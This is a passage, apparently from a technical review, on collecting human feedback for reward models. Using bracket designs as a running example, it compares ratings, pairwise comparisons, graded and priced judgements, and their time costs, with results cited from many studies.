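In their example, a design with true value r between 0 and 1 gets an average rating of r². Two good designs with true values of 0.9 and 0.8 get average ratings of 0.81 and 0.64, so the gap between them grows from 0.10 to 0.17. Two poor designs with true values of 0.3 and 0.2 get 0.09 and 0.04, so the gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.05. This imitates raters with strong tastes, who exaggerate some differences and play down others. The random noise also grows with the value of the design.

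Ji and colleagues proved that learning from comparisons has a better guarantee than learning from ratings when the ratings are strongly biased and the comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model without such a bias. When they also gave the comparisons a bias, and bias and uncertainty were equally strong in both forms, comparisons had no provable advantage. This result is about guarantees, so it does not show that the two forms would perform equally well in practice. The disagreement is therefore over whether people are less biased when they compare, which mathematics alone can't settle.

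### Recent experiments

Zhao and colleagues provide the most careful recent test because the same experts both rated and compared the same paintings. Three panels of five specialists each judged 50 paintings of one kind. They rated every painting for brushwork, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. After two days' rest, they compared 612 pairs on the same five qualities, with ties allowed.

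The experts agreed with each other more often when they compared paintings than when they rated them. All five chose the same painting in 42.4 percent of the 612 pairs when they compared them directly, and agreed on 28.7 percent when Zhao and colleagues converted their ratings into choices on the same pairs. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.373 for the comparisons and 0.306 for the converted ratings. Part of the gap may be due to the five-point scale, which forces many ties.

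Five experts can share a mistake, so their agreement doesn't show that they are accurate. The closest thing to a check on accuracy used three broad groups of paintings, high, medium and low, that the experts had settled by discussion. Rankings from comparisons put one painting from each group in the right order 92 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for rankings from ratings. But each expert compared each painting about 24 times and rated it only once per quality, so the rankings from comparisons used far more data. The experts also always rated the paintings first, so they knew them better by the time they compared them.

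Comparisons had problems too. When the experts saw some pairs a second time, they repeated their first answer in 78 to 93 percent of cases, depending on the expert. One expert never declared a tie and another declared one for more than a quarter of the pairs, much as two raters might use a scale differently. Every expert also chose the painting labelled A more than half the time, and one chose it for 70 percent of pairs. This indicates a bias towards one position if the labels were random, but not if the better paintings tended to be labelled A.

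Neither method was clearly faster. The typical time to rate one painting on all five qualities ranged from 12 to 46 seconds depending on the expert, while the typical time to compare a pair ranged from 21 to 28 seconds. Ratings took about 7 hours in total and comparisons about 108 hours, an average of 34 seconds per painting and 42 seconds per pair. By the break-even calculation, ratings would be the better use of these experts' time on an even pair if the noise in the ratings was below about 1.1 units of utility.

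Other studies disagree about speed.

- Bethi, Jhade and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments*, found a large saving when five people judged paintings. They took an average of 10.71 seconds per item to compare and 27.28 seconds to rate.
- *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports no significant saving when eight people judged how well captions fitted pictures. A rating took about 10 seconds, much of it spent reading the caption. The participants nevertheless found comparing more natural.
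- *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021) describes a study in which 100 people judged computer-generated gestures. Comparing made for a shorter session, but the participants could play both videos at once when comparing and had to watch them singly when rating.

The time saved by comparing seems to depend at least as much on how long the items take to read or watch as on how much thought the judgement needs. Someone who compares two captions still has to read both, whereas two videos playing side by side take no longer to watch than one. The explanation given in the caption study is that comparing saves more time when a judgement needs more thought. Zhao and colleagues' results don't fit this well, since their experts had to think about five qualities and still saved little time. The two smaller studies had only five and eight participants, too few to settle the matter.

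In an older experiment, *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars* (2016), 600 crowd workers judged ten popular paintings with one to five stars, with any positive whole number, and by comparing all 45 pairs. Each worker then saw the three resulting rankings, unlabelled, and picked the one that best matched their taste. Workers picked the ranking from comparisons most often, whichever method came last, although they leaned towards the method they had just used. That ranking used 45 answers instead of 10 and took clearly longer to collect. This is good evidence for a full set of comparisons, but not for the accuracy of a single one.

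### Which tasks resemble judging a design?

None of these experiments asked engineers to judge structures, so the results apply to engineering only to the extent that the tasks are similar. Estimating the area of a circle is similar to judging one visible property of a bracket, such as which of two has the thicker arm. Comparing helped most with circles, but an engineer would use a program to measure that kind of property.

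The taglines and search results have no correct answer, so they are closer to questions of appearance or customer taste. For both, the difference between comparing and rating was small, and for taglines it slightly favoured rating. Workers disagreed about the taglines 42 to 44 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent that random answers would have produced, so neither method revealed much shared taste.

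Zhao and colleagues' results are more encouraging for comparisons. Agreement improved most for overall quality and artistic conception, which are the hardest of the five to define, and least for colour. Their judges were also more like the people who would train a design tool, because they were specialists applying written criteria to images. An engineer who asks colleagues to compare the overall appearance of brackets could reasonably expect a similar gain in agreement, but probably not much time saved per answer.

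Looking for defects resembles the spelling task. A worker has to read two paragraphs closely to tell which has more mistakes, and comparing reduced the error only from 42 to 40 percent. Similarly, an engineer has to check where each arm meets its support to notice that one of bracket C's arms stops short of its bolt, and seeing bracket B alongside does little to help.

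## Can comparisons show how much better one design is than another?

With enough comparisons, an engineer can rank a batch of brackets by quality, but cannot tell whether the best one is good enough to use. The comparisons give some information about how much better the best bracket is than the next one, but only through how often judges disagree.

### The missing zero point

The Bradley–Terry formula contains only differences in utility, so a program that fits the model needs an extra rule to settle on one set of numbers. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) uses a common rule, that the utilities must add up to zero. Under that rule, A gets 1.67, B gets 0.67 and C gets −2.33. Zero is then the average utility of the designs the judges saw, so some brackets get positive scores even if none is usable.

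This matters when a program generates several designs and keeps the highest-scoring one, which may only be the least bad. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, studied the problem in language models. With 32 candidate answers instead of 1, more than twice as many unacceptable answers got through.

Their remedy is to let the judge answer "neither". They give that answer a utility of 0, so that

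P(A is chosen) = exp(u_A) / (1 + exp(u_A) + exp(u_B)).

A judge comparing brackets A and B picks A 67 percent of the time, B 24 percent and neither 9 percent. A judge comparing two brackets like C rejects both 79 percent of the time. With "neither" as an option, a bracket's utility is the logarithm of how often judges choose it divided by how often they choose "neither", and a positive score means that it is acceptable. In Rho and Lee's experiments, a pass mark based on such scores reduced false acceptances by 70 percent. The threshold for acceptability can differ between prompts, as it might between load cases.

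A judge who answers "neither" is in effect giving two "no" labels, so an engineer could get similar information by adding some yes/no labels to ordinary comparisons. The "neither" answer is easy to collect, but it isn't always used. Rho and Lee point out that HelpSteer2-Preference, a published set of comparisons, already included a label for pairs with no valid response, but its makers removed those pairs before training.

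### A scale built from disagreement

If judges compare each pair once and make no mistakes, their comparisons give no information about how far apart the designs are. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (2024) illustrates this with three routes across a grid: a good one, a bad one and a slightly worse one. Comparing every pair puts the routes in the right order but doesn't show that the good route is much better than the other two.

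The Bradley–Terry model estimates the gap between two designs from how consistently one beats the other. If A beats B in 73 of 100 comparisons, the estimated gap is 1 unit, and if B beats C in 95 of 100, it is about 3. The second estimate is much less precise, because one comparison of B and C gives only 0.045 units of information about the gap, against 0.25 for two equally good brackets. The engineer therefore needs more than five times as many comparisons for the same precision. If B won 92 of the 100 comparisons with C, the estimated gap would be 2.4. With 98 wins it would be 3.9, and with 100 it would be infinite. For wide gaps, each further unit multiplies the number of comparisons needed by about 2.7. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) notes the same exponential growth, and questions whether any true numerical score exists if people only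 ever compare.

Most training sets contain a single judgement of each pair, so a reward model has to estimate win rates by pooling similar pairs. Even perfect win rates could mislead about how much better one design is. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare two improvements to a chatbot's answers: correcting an obvious spelling mistake and replacing dangerous medical advice with accurate information. Almost everyone would choose the improved answer in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model treats the two improvements as equally large. The equivalent flaws in a bracket would be a burr that a worker could file off in a minute and an arm that doesn't reach its bolt. More comparisons wouldn't separate the two flaws, because judges agree that each makes the bracket worse.

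Inferring how much better one design is from how often people disagree also requires knowing the exact rule that connects the two. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) considers another version of the Bradley–Terry model, in which A beats B with probability u_A/(u_A + u_B). If bracket C has a utility of 1 under this rule, the same win rates give B a utility of 20 and A a utility of 55.

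| Pair | Win rate of the better bracket | Gap under the usual rule | Gap under the alternative rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 73% | 1 | 35 |
| B and C | 95% | 3 | 19 |

The step from C to B is three times as large as the step from B to A under the usual rule, but only about half as large under the alternative. Both rules predict the same choices for every pair, so no number of comparisons could show which is right.

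Judges can also disagree for reasons other than quality. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses judges who don't look closely and fall back on a default, such as a preference for familiar formats. A Bradley–Terry model can fit their choices perfectly and still rank some pairs in the opposite order from careful judgement. A hurried engineer might likewise favour brackets with a conventional triangular shape.

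### A proof that order is not enough

Comparisons do not record how strong a preference is, and Whitfill and Slocum stated this problem as a theorem about language models. In their example, one model corrects a dangerous error in a medical answer, which is worth 100 units to the user. Another makes small improvements to spelling and style in two other answers, worth 0.2 units each. The second model wins two comparisons to one, although the first model's correction is worth far more.

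The theorem states that no algorithm that learns only from comparisons can pick the best available model for every possible set of preferences. The proof is short and also applies to design generators. Suppose that one version of a generator makes better wall brackets, another makes better shelf brackets, and no version is best at both. Two engineers agree on which designs are better, but one mostly needs wall brackets and the other mostly needs shelf brackets. They give identical comparisons, so the algorithm has to pick the same version for both, and one of them gets the wrong version.

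The theorem treats every comparison as a noiseless win, so it does not rule out using the rate of disagreement as a measure of strength. Whitfill and Slocum instead use the spelling example and their data to argue against that measure. They also checked whether such trade-offs occur in training by following 100 test examples during direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. For 27 percent of the examples, the model's error was higher at the end of training than at the start, even though the average error fell.

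Zhao, Dai and Awasthi had proved a related result a few months earlier. They imagine a model that has several strategies for answering but can't always tell which one suits a query. In the worst case, even with unlimited error-free comparisons, its average utility falls below the best achievable by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. The strategy that gets passed over is typically a good compromise that seldom wins on any single query but does well overall. A small number of numerical judgements is enough to keep the loss within a fixed factor. Because comparisons can't identify the best option exactly, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) also examines how much utility is lost by relying on them.

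Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) proved a more hopeful result in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, that one comparison per person can be enough to find the option with the highest average utility. They assume that utility is a weighted sum of known features, that everyone's weights have the same overall size, and that the researcher can ask about any trade-off between features. The last assumption explains much of the difference between this result and Whitfill and Slocum's. An engineer who chooses a bracket with a thicker arm and a rougher outline over one with a thinner arm and a smoother outline reveals which difference matters more. Whitfill and Slocum allow comparisons only between answers to the same prompt, so nobody has to weigh an improvement on one prompt against an improvement on another.

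### Putting a price on an improvement

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking people what an improvement is worth in money. A labeller picks the better of two answers and states the most that he or she would pay to get it instead of the worse one. If the stated amount is w, training adjusts the scores r to reduce the squared error

(r(better) − r(worse) − w)².

Money has a meaningful scale, since an improvement worth $5 is worth as much as five improvements worth $1 each. Some labellers name larger amounts than others, so Whitfill and Slocum divided each labeller's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts.

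Whitfill and Slocum hired five labellers, some undergraduates and some freelancers, who made more than 25,000 judgements. The labellers reported that naming an amount added roughly 6 to 10 percent to the time for each comparison, a figure the two researchers call anecdotal. When several labellers judged the same small set, they agreed about 67 percent of the time.

A model trained on the amounts predicted held-out amounts with 55.92 percent less squared error than a model trained on the comparisons alone, so the amounts contain a consistent signal that the Bradley–Terry model doesn't recover from choices. This result doesn't show that the amounts measure real value, and the model trained on them had an advantage because it was tested on the same kind of number.

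Three further experiments tested whether training on the amounts leads to better models. In the first, people judged individual answers and then chose between two models that differed on only three prompts. Training on amounts picked the preferred model in 90.3 percent of 401 cases, compared with 83.3 percent for training on comparisons. This is the most direct test of the theorem, although Whitfill and Slocum had piloted several versions and expanded the one with promising results. The second experiment used a computer program as the judge, so the amounts were free of human error. Training on them raised the average score 50 percent more than training on comparisons did.

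The third used the real judgements to train a full language model.

| Measure | Trained on comparisons | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the answer that the labeller preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by the stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as rated by an AI model | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| The same, for differences in substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
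| The same, for differences in style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pattern fits the theory, because the amounts improved results on important cases and worsened them on matters of style. But the gains were small, and both models favoured the preferred answer only about half the time. The results also depended heavily on how far training could move the model from its starting point. With a looser limit, the overall figures were 50 percent for comparisons and 65 percent for amounts. With a tighter limit, both were 34 percent.

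Nobody paid the amounts they named. Whitfill and Slocum cite economics research that finds no major difference between stated and real payments, but other evidence suggests some caution. *LifeVal* (2026) compared what people said they would pay for AI help with everyday tasks against household spending, wages and reported emotions, and found only a moderate relationship (R² of about 0.4). *PRISM-X* (2026) collected 8,460 bids of up to $10 for weekly chatbot subscriptions, and 18.2 percent were zero. If a person bids zero for two models, the bids don't show which is worse. Engineers may find it natural to price a fault that costs money to repair, but probably less natural to price a bracket's appearance.

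### When the missing information matters in design

The missing zero point is harmless for an engineer who generates brackets for one load case at a time. Guidance uses the gradient of the log score, and the utility estimate u from a reward model trained on comparisons can serve as that log score. Adding a constant such as 10 to u doesn't change its gradient. The unit of the scale does affect the size of the gradient, but the engineer can compensate by changing the guidance strength.

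The constant does matter if the program first converts u into a probability of approval, because the gradient is then multiplied by the probability of rejection. For a bracket with utility 1, that probability is 0.27, but it falls to 0.02 if the constant adds 3 and raises the bracket's score to 4.

Combining several criteria brings back the problem of scale. Suppose an engineer trains one reward model on comparisons of brackets' appearance and another on comparisons of how easy they are to make, then adds the two scores with equal weight. If judges are more consistent about appearance, the appearance scores will be more spread out and have more influence on the total, even if the engineer cares more about ease of manufacture.

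Adding the scores also lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, define an answer as good if it would beat a chosen reference answer, which also supplies the missing zero point. If one bracket beats the reference 90 percent of the time on both appearance and manufacture, and another does so 99 percent of the time on appearance but only 45 percent on manufacture, their Bradley–Terry scores add up to the same total, 4.4. Wang and colleagues instead add the logarithms of the probabilities. This is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.81 for the first bracket and 0.45 for the second. The method assumes that the judgements on the two criteria are independent, and it needs a suitable reference for each load case.

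Trade-offs between load cases arise when one network or one setting has to serve them all. For example, a stronger guidance setting might reattach loose arms in a few heavily loaded brackets but make the outlines of many light ones slightly rougher. Counting wins would favour the weaker setting. Whitfill and Slocum proved which changes to the scores leave the ranking of models the same. For designs, this means the scores for each load case can include a different constant, but one unit has to be worth the same in every load case. Comparisons within each load case can't guarantee this. Comparisons across load cases might help, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) recommends comparing answers to different prompts, though its reason is that such pairs tend to differ more, which makes them easier to judge.

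Some researchers respond by ignoring the size of the scores. *GOPO* (2026) trains language models using only the rank of each answer's score. Guidance can't do this because it needs a gradient, which ranks don't have.

### Graded comparisons

A graded comparison falls between a plain comparison and a price. The judge says whether a design is "slightly better" or "much better", which Ge and colleagues consider easier for people than giving a numerical value. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021), people used a slider to show how much they preferred one robot movement to another. The paper's two user studies suggest that robots learned more effectively from the slider than from strict choices.

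Suppose a judge answers "much better" when the gap seems larger than 2 units, with the same random error as in the Bradley–Terry model. If the program knows this threshold, a graded comparison carries the following information about the gap:

| Pair | True gap | Information in a plain comparison | Information in a graded comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal brackets | 0 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| A and B | 1 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
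| B and C | 3 | 0.045 | 0.20 |

The extra answer adds little information when the two brackets are evenly matched, but more than quadruples it when one is obviously better. It doesn't supply a zero point, since "much better" still describes only the difference between two brackets.

In practice the threshold is unknown. Earlier methods for language models used numbers set by hand. When Meta's developers trained Llama 2, for instance, they tried requiring a lead of 3 units for "significantly better" and 1 unit for "slightly better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead describes methods that learn the thresholds from the judgements. The best of these had the highest average score in 7 of 12 tests against three hand-set methods. On held-out pairs, it predicted the exact answer, out of seven levels, 29.7 percent of the time and came within one level 72.5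 percent of the time.

They also report that the reward model's mistakes were 87 percent smaller on average than with plain comparisons, at 0.50 units rather than 3.83. That figure is hard to interpret because each reward model has its own scale, and their training method penalises large thresholds, which may also shrink the scores. The number of mistakes, which doesn't depend on the scale, fell by 35 percent, from 433 to 282.

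Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) got a less favourable result in *ResponseRank*, which used several signs of strength to rank comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest. Using people's labels of "slight" or "clear" raised the reward model's benchmark score by only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Response times didn't help. Agreement among four judges of the same pair raised the score by 3 points, but this requires four judgements per pair. Disagreement therefore contains useful information about strength, despite Whitfill and Slocum's objection. It can separate close calls from clear ones, but it can't distinguish a clear preference about a burr from one about a detached arm.

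Ratings don't necessarily solve the problem either, since one point may represent a bigger difference in quality on some parts of a person's scale than on others, as Ji and colleagues assumed. Whitfill and Slocum note that a score of 1 out of 5 doesn't mean one-fifth as good as a score of 5. The gaps between ratings can also reflect wording or other surface details. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) has a category for annotators whose ratings of two prompts with the same meaning differ by more than 30 points out of 100.

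A rating scale can still provide a pass mark if the instructions define one, for example by reserving scores below 50 for unusable brackets. To make the gaps between scores meaningful as well, an engineer could use a method that Whitfill and Slocum tried as an alternative to money. One reference improvement counts as 1, and people value every other improvement relative to it. If thickening bracket B's thin member counts as 1, a judge might value reattaching bracket C's arm at 20 and filing off a burr at 0.1.

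## What does it cost to collect enough feedback for a reward model?

The cost of feedback depends on three things:

total time = set-up + (time per judgement × number of judgements).

Before asking for ratings, an engineer has to write a rubric that explains the scores, find example designs for some of them, and let the raters practise until they use the scale similarly. Yes/no labels need only one boundary, but the engineer still has to decide where it lies, such as how thin a member can be. Comparisons need no scale, but the program has to generate at least two designs for every load case, and the judges have to read the load case first.

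Annotators can read a brief once and give several answers about it, which reduces the reading time per answer. In *TASTE* (2026), professional designers read a brief for up to 20 seconds, then judged all six pairs among four graphics for that brief.

### Measured times and pay

In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2026), twenty people each compared the same 600 pairs of phone screens, choosing one of four answers from "A much better" to "B much better". Each person took 2.5 to 4 hours, or 15 to 24 seconds per pair, and earned $15.55 an hour. Each answer therefore cost 6 to 10 cents, and all 12,000 cost roughly $780 to $1,240. If engineers whose time costs $100 an hour answered at the same speed, each answer would cost 42 to 67 cents.

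Asking people to judge each pair on more criteria can save time, but only up to a point. In *The urban right to AI* (2026), 18 people made 42,235 comparisons of images of public spaces. Judging six criteria at once tired them, so the researchers showed three at a time.

### A budget for 30 designs

Suppose an engineer has 30 brackets for one load case. Giving each bracket one yes/no label or one rating takes 30 judgments. Comparing every pair would take 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 comparisons, but ranking the brackets takes far fewer. If the judge makes no mistakes, a common rule of thumb for sorting gives 30 × log₂ 30, or about 147, and merge sort needs at most 119. Linking all the brackets, directly or through others, takes at least 29 comparisons.

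The table is based on assumed times of 6 seconds for a label, close to the speed Kim, Park and Kim reported, and 20 seconds for a comparison, the middle of Peng and colleagues' range. The assumed time for a rating is 16 seconds, because the specialists in Chinese painting took about four-fifths as long to rate as to compare. The set-up times of 10 minutes for labels, 30 for ratings and 5 for comparisons are guesses.

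| Feedback | Judgements | Judging time | With set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no labels | 30 | 3 min | 13 min |
| Ratings | 30 | 8 min | 38 min |
| Comparisons, minimum to link all brackets | 29 | 10 min | 15 min |
| Comparisons, rule of thumb for sorting | 147 | 49 min | 54 min |
| Comparisons, every pair | 435 | 145 min | 150 min |

The time needed to collect feedback depends mostly on the number of pairs, which varies by a factor of 15. The slowest person in Peng and colleagues' study took only about 1.6 times as long as the fastest.

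But these rows don't give equally precise utilities. A fairer budget fixes the precision and asks how many judgements each form needs to reach it. Suppose the target is the precision that one rating per bracket gives when the rating noise σ is 1 unit of utility, or 10 points on the earlier 0 to 100 scale. The difference between two ratings then has variance 2σ². If the engineer spreads n comparisons evenly over all pairs of d designs, the estimated difference has variance of about (d − 1)/(n·I), where I is the information in one comparison. Setting the two variances equal gives

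n = (d − 1)/(2σ²·I).

With 30 brackets and I = 0.20, the value for brackets A and B, the engineer needs about 73 comparisons. The information in one yes/no label is r(1 − r), where r is the chance of a "yes". A bracket one unit from the pass mark needs about 5 labels, and a bracket four units above the mark needs about 57.

| Feedback | Judgements for equal precision | Judging time | With set-up |
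|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 30 | 8 min | 38 min |
| Comparisons | 73 | 24 min | 29 min |
| Yes/no labels, brackets near the pass mark | 150 | 15 min | 25 min |
| Yes/no labels, brackets far above it | 1,700 | 170 min | 180 min |

The figure for comparisons is slightly optimistic, because 73 comparisons can't cover 435 pairs evenly. The figures for labels hold only if each new label is an independent judgement, which usually means asking another person.

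The result depends mainly on how noisy the ratings are. If ratings of the same bracket vary by 5 points instead of 10, matching them takes 290 comparisons, or 97 minutes, and rating is clearly faster. If they vary by 15 points, 32 comparisons are enough, which take 11 minutes.

Set-up time matters too, but less as the batch grows. With 300 brackets and 10-point noise, ratings would take 110 minutes including set-up, and comparisons about 250. The half-hour spent on a rubric therefore saves time overall for 300 brackets, but not for 30.

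### Learning from features

So far, the budget treats each bracket's utility as a separate unknown. A reward model instead calculates scores from features that the brackets share, such as the thickness of their members, so one answer can improve its predictions for many brackets. If utility is a weighted sum of five known features, the model has only five weights to learn, whether the engineer has 30 brackets or 3,000. A neural network has more to learn because it also has to find the features, but it still needs only enough comparisons to cover the ways designs differ, not every pair of designs.

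Peng and colleagues reduced the number of comparisons further by reusing other people's answers. They treated each new user as a weighted mixture of the 20 earlier users and estimated the weights from eight comparisons, which took two to three minutes. In a test with 12 new users, people preferred the resulting screens to those from every alternative, including screens based on their own written preferences.

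The eight comparisons were enough only because the first 20 people had already spent 50 to 80 hours judging. A small engineering team doesn't have that many judgments to start from. Combining everyone's answers into one score wouldn't have worked as well for phone screens, because two people chose the same screen only 62.4 percent of the time.

### Which pairs to compare

The choice of pairs can matter as much as their number. In a comparison graph, each bracket is a point and each compared pair is a line between two points. The graph has to be connected, meaning that a path of lines leads from any bracket to any other. If an engineer splits 30 brackets into two groups of 15 and only compares brackets within the same group, no number of answers will show which group is better.

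A connected graph can still be inefficient. Suppose the engineer links 30 brackets with 29 comparisons, repeating each one often enough that the estimated gap between its two brackets has variance v. If the comparisons form a chain (first with second, second with third, and so on), the estimated gap between the two ends is the sum of 29 estimates and has variance 29v. If the engineer instead compares one reference bracket with each of the others, forming a star, every gap depends on at most two estimates and has a variance of at most 2v. Averaged over all 435 pairs, the variance is 10.3v for the chain and 1.9v for the star.

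Shah and colleagues proved in their 2015 paper how this effect grows with the number of designs, d. With n comparisons, the total squared error over all designs grows in proportion to d²/n when the graph is a star or includes every pair. For a chain, or for two clusters with a single link between them, it grows at least as fast as d³/n. They also tested five kinds of graph on three tasks (judging circles, ages and city distances), with 140 crowd workers for each task. The graph with every pair generally gave the smallest error and the chain the largest.

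A star design, which compares every bracket with the same reference bracket, works badly if the reference is much better or worse than the others, because the answers are then obvious. If the reference is barely acceptable, each comparison amounts to a yes/no label on whether a bracket is acceptable, except that the rater can see an example of the minimum standard.

For small budgets, Shah and colleagues recommend an expander, a graph in which each design has only a few links but no group of designs is nearly cut off. Randomly pairing each bracket with four others usually produces one. For 30 brackets, this takes 60 comparisons, or 20 minutes at the assumed speed.

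If the 30 brackets come from six load cases with five brackets each, it makes sense to compare only the 60 pairs within load cases, so the comparison graph splits into six separate groups. A reward model can still connect the groups if the same features matter in all of them, but it can't learn the importance of a feature that never differs within a pair.

### Choosing informative questions

A program can also choose questions by calculating what the answers are likely to add. Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design*, do this for image generators. They describe each option by a list of features φ and assume that utility is a weighted sum of them. For a comparison of A and B in which either answer is equally likely, the information about the weights is

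¼ · (φ_A − φ_B)(φ_A − φ_B)ᵀ.

Each question comparing designs A and B has a table of numbers, with large entries for the features on which A and B differ most. If two brackets differ only in thickness, the answer gives information only about the weight on thickness. The method adds up the tables for a set of questions and looks for the set that leaves the least uncertainty about future preferences. In the experiments, each question offered four images instead of two. Choosing the questions took about 10 minutes on one graphics processor, before the user answered any of them.

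The weights are unknown at the planning stage, so Schacht and colleagues treat all the options as equally likely to win. This can favour questions with obvious answers, such as a choice between brackets A and C. They also describe a version that updates its plan after each batch of answers, which should reduce the problem.

In the main comparison between planned and random questions, an AI model, GPT-4.1-mini, acted as the judge and picked images in ten styles. After 300 answers per style, the planned questions led to correct predictions of 60.4 percent of new choices, compared with 51.1 percent for random questions and 25 percent for guessing. But random questions did better in three of the ten styles, and by 23 points in one of them. The planned questions' average advantage of 9.4 points may not hold for other styles, because results varied so much between styles that its standard error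 is about 5 points.

Results on language models are similarly mixed. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), questions chosen to cover the range of features worked well early on but then brought little improvement. Questions the current model was most uncertain about started slowly but caught up, and a method that combined the two criteria did best. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared active and random selection at equal budgets and found random selection hard to beat. An engineer with time for only a few dozen answers should therefore make sure that the pairs cover the important differences between designs, but a sophisticated selection method probably won't add much more.

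### Comparing groups

Judging many designs at once also saves time. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that sorts videos of a simulated robot into clusters of similar movements. The user picks two groups, removes any videos that don't belong, and says which group is better. The program turns this answer into several preferences. For groups of five and eight videos, it creates eight pairs, enough to use every video at least once. Using all 40 possible pairs often gave worse results.

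Ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning tried the group tool and an ordinary pairwise tool, in varying order. They spent 21 minutes with each, giving feedback to teach a one-legged robot to move right. They gave 86.7 percent more preferences with the group tool. Of the preferences given with the group tool, 10.8 percent were wrong, compared with 12.8 percent for the pairwise tool. Robots trained on feedback from the group tool scored 60.9 percent higher on average, but with only ten participants this difference was not statistically significant.

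The extra preferences are less useful than the same number of separate answers, because a single mistake about two groups affects every pair made from them. Kompatscher and colleagues' simulations show this effect, as group comparisons trained worse robots than pairwise ones when the program chose the groups and each method was limited to the same number of preferences. Simulated users who chose their own groups did somewhat better than pairwise users, but they chose using the true scores, which real users don't have.

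The group tool also took more effort to learn and use. Each session began with 30 minutes of training on both tools. At the measured rates, the group tool could collect in about 11 minutes the pairwise preferences that would otherwise take 21, so it would take several sessions to save as much time as the training took. Still images of brackets are quicker to scan than videos, which might help. But a small defect, such as bracket C's loose arm, is easy to overlook in a group, and every pair that includes the bracket could then be labeled wrongly.

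### Savings for ratings and yes/no labels

Most of these savings, including learning from shared features and choosing informative questions, are possible with ratings and yes/no labels as well as comparisons. For yes/no labels, an engineer would choose brackets near the pass mark, much as Yoon and colleagues chose to label the guided generator's remaining mistakes. If the noise in ratings is constant, a rating is equally informative for good and bad brackets, so an engineer can plan which brackets to rate without guessing how people will answer.

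There is little direct evidence on how much time active selection saves. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) tested it with a form of feedback closer to yes/no labels, in which people set limits that a solution should meet or must meet. Replacing the selected questions with random ones slowed learning considerably.

An engineer could also judge brackets in groups, rejecting a cluster of disconnected brackets with one click or giving a cluster of similar brackets the same rating. Kompatscher and colleagues tested only comparisons, so we don't know how much effort this would save, if any.

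Ratings and yes/no labels also don't need a connected graph of designs, because every design is judged against the same scale or pass mark. But when several engineers share the work, they all have to judge a shared set of brackets so that a program can correct for differences in strictness.

### Response time as a free signal

A program can record how long each answer takes at no extra cost to the judge. People tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better, so the time could indicate the strength of a preference. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a model in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it favours one option strongly enough. The choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and for a utility gap g the average decision time is proportional to

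tanh(g/2)/(g/2).

If comparing two equal brackets takes 10 seconds on average, comparing A and B takes 9.2 seconds, B and C 6.0, and A and C 4.8. The win rates for the last two pairs, 95 and 98 percent, are hard to tell apart, but their average times differ by a fifth. Sawarni and colleagues proved that response times help most in such one-sided comparisons. A single response time is weak evidence, however, because the model implies a standard deviation of about 8 seconds around the 10-second average for two equal brackets.

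Their experiment with images used simulated choices and times, so it couldn't show whether real people behave this way. Kaufmann and colleagues tested both simulated and real data. With simulated times, their method needed 61 to 83 percent as many comparisons as an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to perform equally well. Real judges' times didn't help, perhaps because the judges also had to explain their choices and answer other questions. Using agreement among four judges reduced the number of pairs needed by about 30 percent, but not the total number of judgements.

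Engineers' response times could also be misleading, because a slow response may mean that a defect was hard to see rather than that the decision was close. An engineer may spend 20 seconds looking for a loose arm and then reject the bracket without hesitation.

### Replacing human judges with a model

An AI model that can read images could make thousands of judgements without taking up an engineer's time. How well this works depends on what the judgements are for. In *BrickBench* (2026), a model ranked AI agents that design toy-brick assemblies. As a check, 102 people made 4,080 comparisons, and the resulting ranking agreed with the model's on 34 of the 36 pairs of agents. Each agent's position came from many comparisons, so individual errors could cancel out. A reward model also averages over many answers, but it needs to learn which designs are better, not only which generator is better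 on average.

Agreement on individual designs is lower. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) had ten experts and an AI model compare crystal structures. The model agreed with the expert majority on 80 percent of the 172 comparisons where that majority was clear and the model gave the same answer whichever structure came first. Two experts agreed with each other 86.5 percent of the time on all 200 comparisons, including the harder ones. The researchers concluded that the model could not replace the experts. Checking the model took 2,000 expert judgements, or about 11 hours at 20 seconds each.

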